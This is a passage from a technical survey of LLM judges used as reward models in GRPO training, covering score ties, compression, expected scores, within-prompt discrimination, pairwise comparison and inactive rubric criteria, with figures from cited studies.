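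Using several different judges should help more, because their mistakes differ. Peng and colleagues compared three frontier models and found that only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding logs overlapped. But judges' errors are still far from independent, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

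## Why numerical scores bunch together and tie

Two responses can tie because the judge gives one of them false credit. They can also tie when the judge can roughly tell which is better but its scores are too coarse to show the difference. This second problem mostly affects rewards based on a numerical rating, such as the overall score from 1 to 10 that gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results.

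### How a judgement turns into a tie

Suppose a judge rates the four responses about the feverish child one at a time, from 1 to 10. It has no other response to compare each one with, and most responses look good on their own because they are fluent and on topic. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why judges give generous ratings by default.

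The judge then produces a numerical score the way it produces any other word, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. On a 1–10 scale, most of the probability tends to go to a few high numbers, such as 7, 8 and 9.

Finally, the scoring system keeps one number, usually the most likely one, and discards the rest. If 8 is slightly more likely than 9 for one response and slightly more likely than 7 for another, both responses get an 8. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song, et al., 2025) proves that two different sets of probabilities can produce the same whole-number score.

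Some systems draw the score at random according to the judge's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. This breaks some ties, but partly by luck. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings of each response from each of 12 judges, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

### Severity, compression and ceiling effects

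A severe judge scores every response too low by about the same amount, which leaves the order and the gaps between scores unchanged. Compression shrinks those gaps. A ceiling effect bunches scores at the top of the scale. The table shows how each effect changes the scores of four responses that deserve 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the advantages GRPO would compute from them.

| Judge | Scores | Advantages |
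| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Severe by 2 points | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Compressed to a quarter, decimals kept | 8.75, 8.25, 7.75, 7.25 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| The same, rounded | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Lenient by 4 points, maximum 10 | 10, 10, 9, 7 | 0.82, 0.82, 0, −1.63 |

Severity does no harm here because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Compression does no harm either if the scores keep their decimals, because dividing by the standard deviation widens the gaps between them again. The damage comes from rounding, which makes the second and third responses tie. In practice, the division also magnifies any random errors in the judge's scores that didn't shrink with the real gaps.

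Adjusting the scores later cannot undo a ceiling effect, because two responses that both score 10 stay equal under any rescaling. The ceiling also hides differences between the best responses, and those differences matter more as the policy improves.

### How often judges tie

Girrbach and colleagues measured ties on 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each prompt has two responses, one of which GPT-4 preferred. Llama 70B, judging on a 1–5 scale, gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs (strict agreement) and a higher or equal score in 92.6% (lenient agreement).

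The difference between the two is the share of ties, and whatever is missing from 100% is the share of pairs in the wrong order:

| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
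| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama rarely puts a pair in the wrong order, so its main problem is that it doesn't separate the responses at all.

A finer scale reduces ties, but it only helps if the judge can detect finer differences, and the newly separated pairs aren't always in the right order. For Llama, the 1–10 scale put 11.1% more of the pairs in the right order and 4.3% more in the wrong one. For InternLM, the increases were 17.4% and 17.8%, which is no better than chance.

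### Mathematics and essays

Some judges use much more of the scale than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from the two GPT-OSS judges spread across the range, while those from the two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, even though five of the nine model-written solutions to each problem were wrong.

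The bunching harmed the ranking less than one might expect. The larger Qwen3 judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 71.4% for the larger GPT-OSS judge and 69.0% for the smaller one. Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores for each solution, which probably revealed many differences that a single score would have hidden. The Qwen3 judges did worse at the top of the ranking, where their highest-scoring solution was correct for 61–63% of the problems, compared with 67–72% for the GPT-OSS judges.

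Son and colleagues also gave the GPT-OSS judges two other prompts, one asking for a score from 0 to 7 and the other asking only whether the solution was correct. The order barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between prompts.

The best evidence on severity comes from August 2026. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) fixed its main hypotheses before having 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks and the most severe scored 189 points below. Yet their correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

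A spread like this wouldn't affect the advantages, but it could mislead a developer who changed judges during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5, so switching from 4.5 to 4.6 could make a policy look suddenly worse. Correcting each version's average against human marks would remove the false drop.

The essay study also found signs of compression. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. These figures are upper bounds on the compression, because human marks also contain errors. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a marker was too harsh, and a second marker would score them higher even without compression.

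Sunkavalli therefore ran a stricter check on four sets of English essays, each scored by two human markers, using one marker's scores to sort the essays by quality and the other's to measure the judges' errors. All 11 remaining judges compressed the scores on two of the sets. The judges did not compress the scores on the third set, and on the fourth, which contained long narratives, they mostly exaggerated the differences. Compression therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

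### When the material really is uniformly good

Bunched scores don't always mean that the judge is at fault. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, mostly had judges rate reference texts that people had written, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores bunched near the top. When the same judges rated real outputs from translation and summarization systems, the averages fell and the scores spread out:

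| Judge | Human references: mean (standard deviation) | System outputs: mean (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

A study that uses only good responses can make a judge look less discriminating than it is. But a wider spread of scores doesn't prove that the judge ranked the system outputs correctly. Uniformly good responses also don't explain the ties in Girrbach and colleagues' pairs, where GPT-4 preferred one response, or the high scores for incorrect mathematics.

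A response group in training probably resembles the human references more than the system outputs, because one policy writes all the responses to the same prompt and the real differences between them may be small. A pairwise judge may detect such differences more easily.

### What the choice of number range changes

If judges are biased towards certain numbers, their scores should depend on where those numbers fall in the range. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by having GPT-5-mini judge its own responses to 2,284 prompts. They repeated the test with 13 number ranges and changed nothing else.

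On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the maximum score 78.9% of the time. At that rate, two responses scored independently would both get a 5 62% of the time. Many of the prompts were mathematics, science and coding questions with checkable answers, so some of these top scores were surely deserved. But scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, averaged 97.4 after rescaling to 0–100, which leaves very little room to distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

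Further tests on ranges with unusual limits show most clearly the judge's tendency to repeat certain numbers. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases and seldom used the maximum. Because 7.0 rescales to only 80 out of 100, 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on an ordinary 0–100 range. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, only 12.1% differed by that much, because the judge's most frequent score, 2.0, is close to the maximum.

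Kim and colleagues found that telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response partly fixes this. When the judge scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 scores fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one mathematics benchmark, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

This makes scores from different ranges easier to compare, but it may not help a policy learn. Bringing scores closer to the 0–5 range also brings them closer to its maximum. With the instruction, the judge gave the maximum score to 95.4% of the mathematics responses. A developer would do better to choose the range by how well it separates responses to the same prompt, which the study didn't measure.

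### Reading more from the same judgement

Since much of the information disappears when the system keeps one number, one remedy is to use all the probabilities. The expected score multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

expected score = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Suppose the judge gives Responses 1 and 3 to the parent these probabilities:

| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected score |
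| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| Response 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 7.6 |

The most likely score is 8 for both responses, so they tie. But most of the remaining probability is above 8 for Response 1 and below 8 for Response 3, so Response 1 has the higher expected score. Drawing one score at random for each would put Response 1 ahead 54% of the time, tied 32% and behind 14%.

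Now add the other two responses, with expected scores of 8.0 and 7.1:

| Response | Most likely score | Advantage | Expected score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.58 | 8.3 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.58 | 8.0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.58 | 7.6 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 7 | −1.73 | 7.1 | −1.44 |

Training on the most likely scores would reinforce the first three responses equally, whereas training on the expected scores would favour the best one and discourage Response 3.

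This only helps if the decimals carry real information. Girrbach and colleagues tested that by comparing expected scores with ordinary 1–10 scores on ten sets of response pairs, breaking ties in the ordinary scores at random. Using expected scores raised average accuracy from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 78% to 82% for Selene-1 70B (a model trained as a judge) and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. If the decimals were noise, the two methods should have been about equally accurate.

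They also tried two other ways of getting a finer score. One asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other uses a probe, a small classifier trained on pairs of better and worse responses, which reads the judge's internal activations just before it gives its rating.

In the test most relevant to training, the judges ranked 22 responses to the same prompt. But 22 different models wrote them, so they probably varied more than one policy's responses would. The table shows the average rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking over 1,000 prompts.

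| Judge | 1–10 score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

Expected scores helped three of the judges but failed for the other two. Qwen3 14B's ranking became worse than a random one, and Prometheus, another model trained as a judge, didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number. Probes worked for both, but they were trained on the same dataset that supplied the test prompts. The probes for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B did slightly worse than ordinary scores when the training pairs came from elsewhere. A developer would therefore need to check any of these methods on labelled examples for the particular judge.

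*TrustJudge* combines the expected score with a finer scale. The judge rates each response out of 100 instead of 5, and the method normalizes the probabilities of the permitted scores so that they add up to 1. Wang, Song and colleagues checked how often the scores conflicted with the same judge's direct comparison of two responses. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. The expected score alone reduced them to 17.1%, and the finer scale alone to 17.9%. Part of the drop is automatic because expected scores rarely tie, and a tie counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

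There is less evidence from training. Wang, Song and colleagues used their scores to choose pairs of better and worse responses, then trained two small models to prefer the better ones. Using these scores instead of ordinary 5-point scores raised the win rate in a GPT-4o evaluation from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. After correcting for response length, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points. The experiment didn't test GRPO, which uses every score in the group instead of selected pairs. Girrbach and colleagues leave open whether a policy could learn to exploit these finer scores.

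*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", judges that assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no text. On seven sets of human ratings, it compared how often the most likely answer and the expected level, rounded to the nearest permitted one, matched the ratings. For one model, Jev, the expected level matched significantly more often on four sets and never significantly less often. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, it was significantly better on two sets and worse on two. But rounding discards the decimals, so this doesn't test how well the expected level separates similar responses.

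All of these methods need more than the judge's written answer. Expected scores require token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide, and probes require access to the model's internals. If the judge writes a critique before scoring, it may also assign most of the probability to one score, because the critique already implies that score.

Without that access, a developer can approximate the expected score by averaging several ratings. In Son and colleagues' tests, an average of eight scores was typically within half a point of the 64-score average on a 10-point scale. That error is not much smaller than the 0.7-point gap between Responses 1 and 3, and eight ratings for each of 16 responses would already take 128 judge calls per prompt. Sunkavalli found that repeated marking made the essay scores more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than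 a second human marker's.

Finer scores can also turn harmless exact ties into small differences that GRPO magnifies. If every response in a group deserves an 8, for example, the expected scores might range from 7.98 to 8.03. *TrustJudge* has an optional tolerance that treats nearly equal scores as ties, and Wang, Song and colleagues recommend setting it slightly above zero.

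## Telling apart responses to the same prompt

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with reference labels, such as human ratings, across a whole dataset. A judge can pass this check and still fail to pick the better of two answers to the same question, because some questions get better answers than others. A judge that gives high scores to all answers about the common cold and low scores to all answers about rare drug interactions may agree fairly well with the labels, but its scores don't help with best-of-N selection or GRPO, which compare only responses to the same prompt.

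### Prompt means and residuals

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits each score into two parts:

score = prompt mean + residual

The prompt mean is the average score of all the responses to a prompt. The residual is how far one response's score lies above or below that average. The reference labels can be split the same way. Correlation over the whole dataset mixes agreement on prompt means with agreement on residuals, but selection and GRPO depend only on the residuals.

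In Landesberg's example, four candidate responses to one prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same score. Selection is then a random draw with an average value of 0.74, although a response worth 0.90 was available. Now add a harder prompt whose responses are each worth 0.50 less:

| | Reference labels | Judge's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier prompt | 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
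| Harder prompt | 0.40, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the labels across the eight responses. But they don't help choose between responses to the same prompt, and every advantage in training would be zero.

### Measuring selection within a prompt

Landesberg recommends several measures that would expose this judge:

- **Within-prompt correlation** is the correlation between the judge's residuals and the labels' residuals.
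- **Tie rate** is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that get identical scores.
- **Top-1 accuracy** is how often the judge's highest-scoring response is also the one with the highest label, with ties broken at random.
- **Recovery** is how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieves:

recovery = (average label of the judge's choices − average label of random choices) / (average label of the best responses − average label of random choices)

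In the example, the tie rate is 100%, top-1 accuracy is 25% and recovery is zero. The within-prompt correlation is undefined because the judge's residuals are all zero.

Recovery can be negative. A judge that always chose the response worth 0.70 on the easier prompt would have a recovery of (0.70 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or −27%. If it chose the one worth 0.68, recovery would be −40%. Top-1 accuracy counts both choices as wrong. The within-prompt correlation is probably the most relevant of the four measures for training, since GRPO uses the scores of all the responses, not just the winner's.

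### What a correlation of 0.47 was worth

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
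| Recovery | 21.0% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These shares show where the 0.47 came from. The residuals contribute their correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their two variance shares:

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from the prompt means. With the same variance shares, a judge that could not tell responses to the same prompt apart would therefore still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, while one that ordered and spaced them perfectly would reach only about 0.63.

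The judge used only about 20 different scores, which explains many of the ties. The labels tied in just 16% of pairs. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this accuracy to 55.2%.

Across five judges, recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response to break ties cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the accuracy of the judge's choices by only 3 points.

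Landesberg used stored scores from an earlier project, unchanged, as the reference labels. These scores are a proxy for quality, so the judge may have been right in some cases where it disagreed with them. But label errors can't be the whole explanation, because the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30% on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer was simply right or wrong.

Landesberg didn't train a policy either, so the consequences for training are an inference from how the advantage works. The experiment closest to training drew four responses to each prompt from a single model, as GRPO does. GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and the stronger GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. This pilot had only 24 prompts, so the figures could easily change in a larger test.

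### Easy comparisons and stronger judges

Each prompt in the main test also had a fifth response, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Including it makes the same judge look much better:

| Measure | Four ordinary responses | With the unhelpful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Right order when scores differ | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

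The judge's ability to tell the four ordinary responses apart didn't change. Even recovery is misleading here, because random choice now sometimes picks the terrible response, so the judge can beat it just by avoiding that response, which is easy. A developer should therefore test a judge on responses as similar to each other as the ones it will compare in use. For training, that means several samples from the current policy.

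Judges also differ a lot from one another. Landesberg compared five on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation exceeds the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it can help in choosing between judges. But an overall correlation such as 0.56 doesn't mean that the judge's selections are reliable. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain from choosing among four responses requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters requires about 0.76.

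### Asking which response is better

If a judge can detect differences but gives tied scores, asking it to compare two responses directly should help. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. Direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs, and 78.5% of those picks were right. Accuracy ranged from 66% for pairs with close labels to 94% for pairs with labels far apart.

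The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Choosing between two responses is also easier than choosing among four. With four, the advantage of comparison sometimes disappeared:

| Test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four responses, some pairs missing (3,741 prompts) | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
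| Four responses, all six pairs (100 prompts) | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four responses, all six pairs (40 prompts) | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the last two tests, the judge compared every pair of responses. This used more than twice as many tokens as scoring the four separately, but recovery was lower. Limiting the comparisons to the same number of tokens as separate scoring didn't close the gap for either judge.

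These reversals come from small samples. The GPT-5 result is also hard to reconcile with the larger tests, since separate scores recovered 79.8% in this test and only about 21% in the larger ones. The tests must differ greatly in something besides the judging method, perhaps the prompts or the labels. The results are a reason to test comparisons on full groups before relying on them, but they don't show that comparisons are generally worse.

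*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of a simulated lander's flights, for which the true reward was known. The judges scored each description separately, compared two at a time, or ranked a whole group at once. Both were more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The stronger judge scored less accurately than the weaker one because it gave so many flights a 0 or a 9 that half of its pairs tied. When it ranked the group, only 2.7% of the pairs tied. Ranking a group takes a single call, so it may avoid much of the computation that pairwise judging requires, though long medical or research answers would be harder to rank together than short flight descriptions.

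Comparing responses introduces position bias, an error that separate scores don't have. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when the same response came second. The shift reached 25 points for one system, so it wouldn't cancel out in a ranking. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for this but doubles the number of calls.

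Anand also found that judges ranked systems much more reliably by comparing responses than by scoring them separately. Anand estimated how reliable a single judge's rankings would be with unlimited prompts, where 1 is perfect. The result was 0.986 for comparisons and between 0.60 and 0.80 for separate scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, depending on the judges and the scoring instructions. But these figures apply to ranking whole systems, and averaging over many prompts hides errors on individual ones.

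Some developers already use comparisons in training. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks the responses in a group through a tournament, with the judge seeing each pair in both orders. Comparing every response with one fixed response takes less compute, but it only works if the fixed response is similar in quality to the policy's. *QUEST* (2026), which trains a research agent, first used a judge to score reports against a rubric, and about half of the scores were near the maximum. It then compared each report with one from a stronger teacher model. The policy lost nearly every time early in training, so almost all the rewards were zero. The reports may have differed considerably in quality, but neither method produced a usable signal.

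### Finding one sound run among several flawed ones

Research agents are harder to judge because the judge may have to read a long record of searches and reasoning as well as the final report. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 472 pairs of such records or reports. To make each pair, they took a real run from a strong agent and had a language model plant one fault at a known place, such as a claim that the evidence didn't support, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Human annotators checked that the fault was in the edited version and not in the original.

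A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the flawed version. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with reasoning faults, 54.5% with tool-use faults, and 47.5% with faults in the final report. These figures aren't comparable with a 50% guessing rate because a tie counts as a failure. Ties were probably very common. For example, Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 pairs with reasoning faults, which would be practically impossible if it had ordered each pair at random.

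Wang, He and colleagues then asked judges to find the original among four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy fell, most when the judge had to assess full records of the agent's work. Some of that drop is expected, because the original now has to outscore every flawed version instead of just one. If a judge had an independent 50% chance of scoring the original above each of five flawed versions, it would choose correctly only about 3% of the time. The real chances aren't independent, because every comparison uses the same score for the original, but accuracy on single pairs still overstates how well a judge will select from a group.

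With a rubric, scoring a run step by step instead of as a whole raised accuracy on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single bad step is easier to notice when the judge doesn't have to weigh it against dozens of good ones. Faults that depend on the whole run, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect when the judge saw everything at once. Pairwise judging with written reasoning gave the highest accuracies but was also among the most expensive methods.

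### Judges released since mid-2026

Newer judges do much better when answers can be checked. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested them on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, and on a benchmark that has 16 responses per prompt and definite correct answers.

| Judge | Best of 4 | Best of 16, checkable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 75.7% |
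| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 88.5% | 94.6% |

Reasoning before the verdict helped most on the checkable answers, where it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 17 points. A reference answer had a similar effect. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per prompt and gave it to 14 decision models, which write no text. They chose a correct response 87% to 93% of the time with the reference, compared with at most 79% without it. With Jev as the judge, this method cost about a sixteenth as much as using GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

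The best-of-4 results don't carry over directly to a policy's response group. Landesberg found that ordinary separate scores recovered 86.7% of the possible gain on RewardBench 2, about four times as much as on the Chatbot Arena responses, so the RewardBench 2 responses are probably much easier to tell apart. On open-ended helpfulness, the generative judges in Subramanian's study correlated with human ratings at only 0.43 to 0.44. Those are overall correlations, so the judges' agreement with people on responses to the same prompt could be even weaker.

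Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured that agreement more directly. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses on which a user had voted. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, knowing which prompts get good answers doesn't help. Han and Kim used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement on individual pairs (kappa) | Correlation with human ranking of nine systems |
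| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The two best judges ranked the nine systems in almost the same order as the voters did, although they often disagreed with the voters on individual pairs. Many of these disagreements cancel out when a ranking averages over hundreds of pairs. Judges can also agree with one another more on rankings than on individual verdicts. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but kappa for their individual verdicts was only 0.53 to 0.64.

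Training also averages over many prompts, but this doesn't cancel out preferences that recur across prompts. Han and Kim looked for such shared preferences in the three cheaper judges. On 15.8% of the pairs where each picked a winner, all three judges disagreed with the voter at once, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

However, each pair had only one vote. If a voter chose the response that most people would consider worse, every good judge would disagree with the vote. The low kappas partly reflect this too. They show that Opus 5.5's preferences were further from those of Arena's voters than Haiku 4.5's were, but not that Opus 5.5 is a worse judge.

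### When people rate the responses about equally

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They also collected 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. They used many votes per item to reduce the noise of single votes, and compared the average human ratings with scores from four language-model judges, six reward models and 56 other language models.

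The models' correlations with people fell when Jiang and colleagues kept only responses of similar quality, and also when they kept only responses that divided the annotators. Part of the drop on responses of similar quality would happen with any judge. When the real differences are smaller, noise makes up more of the variation in both sets of scores, so the correlation falls even if the judge is as accurate as before. The result confirms that similar responses are hard to rank, but it doesn't prove that judges are especially bad at ranking them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute Jiang and colleagues' better-known claim that different models produce very similar outputs, but their criticism doesn't cover the results on judges.

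Jiang and colleagues also raise a problem that better discrimination wouldn't solve. If people like two metaphors equally on average, a judge that consistently scores one higher will teach the policy to favour it. GRPO makes this worse because it magnifies small differences in reward.

Real ties may be common. In the English part of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges on separate criteria, answering "tie" every time would match the reference labels in 58.9% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5. GPT-5 was much better at recognizing the cases with a winner, so its verdicts were more useful than a constant "tie". A low tie rate is a good sign only if the responses really differ, and a pairwise judge used in training needs to be able to answer that neither response is better.

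## Criteria that every response passes or every response fails

A policy may learn little even with a complete rubric and a judge that makes no mistakes. If all the responses in a group pass a criterion, or all fail it, the criterion can't separate them. Such a criterion is inactive. It is saturated if all the responses pass and unreachable if all fail. These labels apply to one group of responses at one point in training, so they can change as the policy changes.

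### Why an inactive criterion cancels out

In the original fever example, all four responses use plain language (D) and none advises giving fluids (C). D adds 1/10 to every reward, so it also adds 1/10 to the group's mean, and its contribution disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. C adds nothing to any reward. Both weights still count towards the 10 in the denominator, but this shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor as the differences between rewards, so it cancels too. Removing both criteria changes the rewards but not the advantages:

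| Response | Reward, all four criteria | Reward, A and B only | Advantage in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.375 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.37 |

Raising C's weight from 1 to 100 would also leave the advantages practically unchanged. Without the division by the standard deviation, the extra weight would shrink the gap between the best and worst rewards from 0.8 to 0.07, and the update for this prompt would shrink with it.

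*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human weights for evaluation but, during training, gives more weight to criteria that currently separate the policy's responses. This method beat the ordinary weighted sum in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. However, it can only redistribute weight among criteria that already separate the responses.

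*RuACT* (2026), a paper on recovering inactive criteria, tests a simple version of this idea. It multiplies each criterion's weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that pass the criterion. The multiplier is 1 for an inactive criterion and 1.5 for one that half the responses pass. In the fever example, A and B both get 1.5, so the advantages stay the same.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) calculates a separate advantage for each criterion, but a criterion on which all the responses get the same verdict still contributes nothing. Shared verdicts cancel out when the verdicts are added up. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each response's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts, so a verdict that all the responses share can change the distances between their rewards. But two responses with identical verdicts still get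 identical rewards, so the judge needs a new criterion to tell them apart.

### How common inactive criteria are

*RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, sampling a group of eight responses per prompt. The 200 training steps gave 122,768 observations, each recording the verdicts on one criterion for one group. The criterion was unreachable (every response failed it) in 25.19% of observations and saturated (every response passed it) in 35.69%. Only the remaining 39% could affect the advantages. The combined share of unreachable and saturated observations stayed close to 60% throughout training, and three-quarters of the groups contained both kinds.

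These shares depend on the group size. A criterion that the policy meets 5% of the time will appear unreachable in about two-thirds of groups of eight. But larger groups would recover only some of the unreachable criteria. When the untrained policy wrote 64 new responses to each prompt, only 21% of the criteria that had been unreachable with eight received at least one pass. The shares also depend on the judge, since false credit can make a criterion look saturated when only some responses meet it.

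Most groups with inactive criteria still have some signal. A group loses all of it only when every response receives the same total reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage collapse. *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found such ties in 10.9% of medical groups from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter policy. In the *RuACT* run, by contrast, 99% of groups contained at least one inactive criterion. A developer who counts only tied groups could therefore miss most of the groups with inactive criteria.

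### Why small differences in reward slow learning

Inactive criteria also reduce the spread of the rewards, because their weight counts in the denominator without creating any differences between responses. In the fever example, the variance of the rewards is 0.085 with all four criteria and 0.133 with only A and B.

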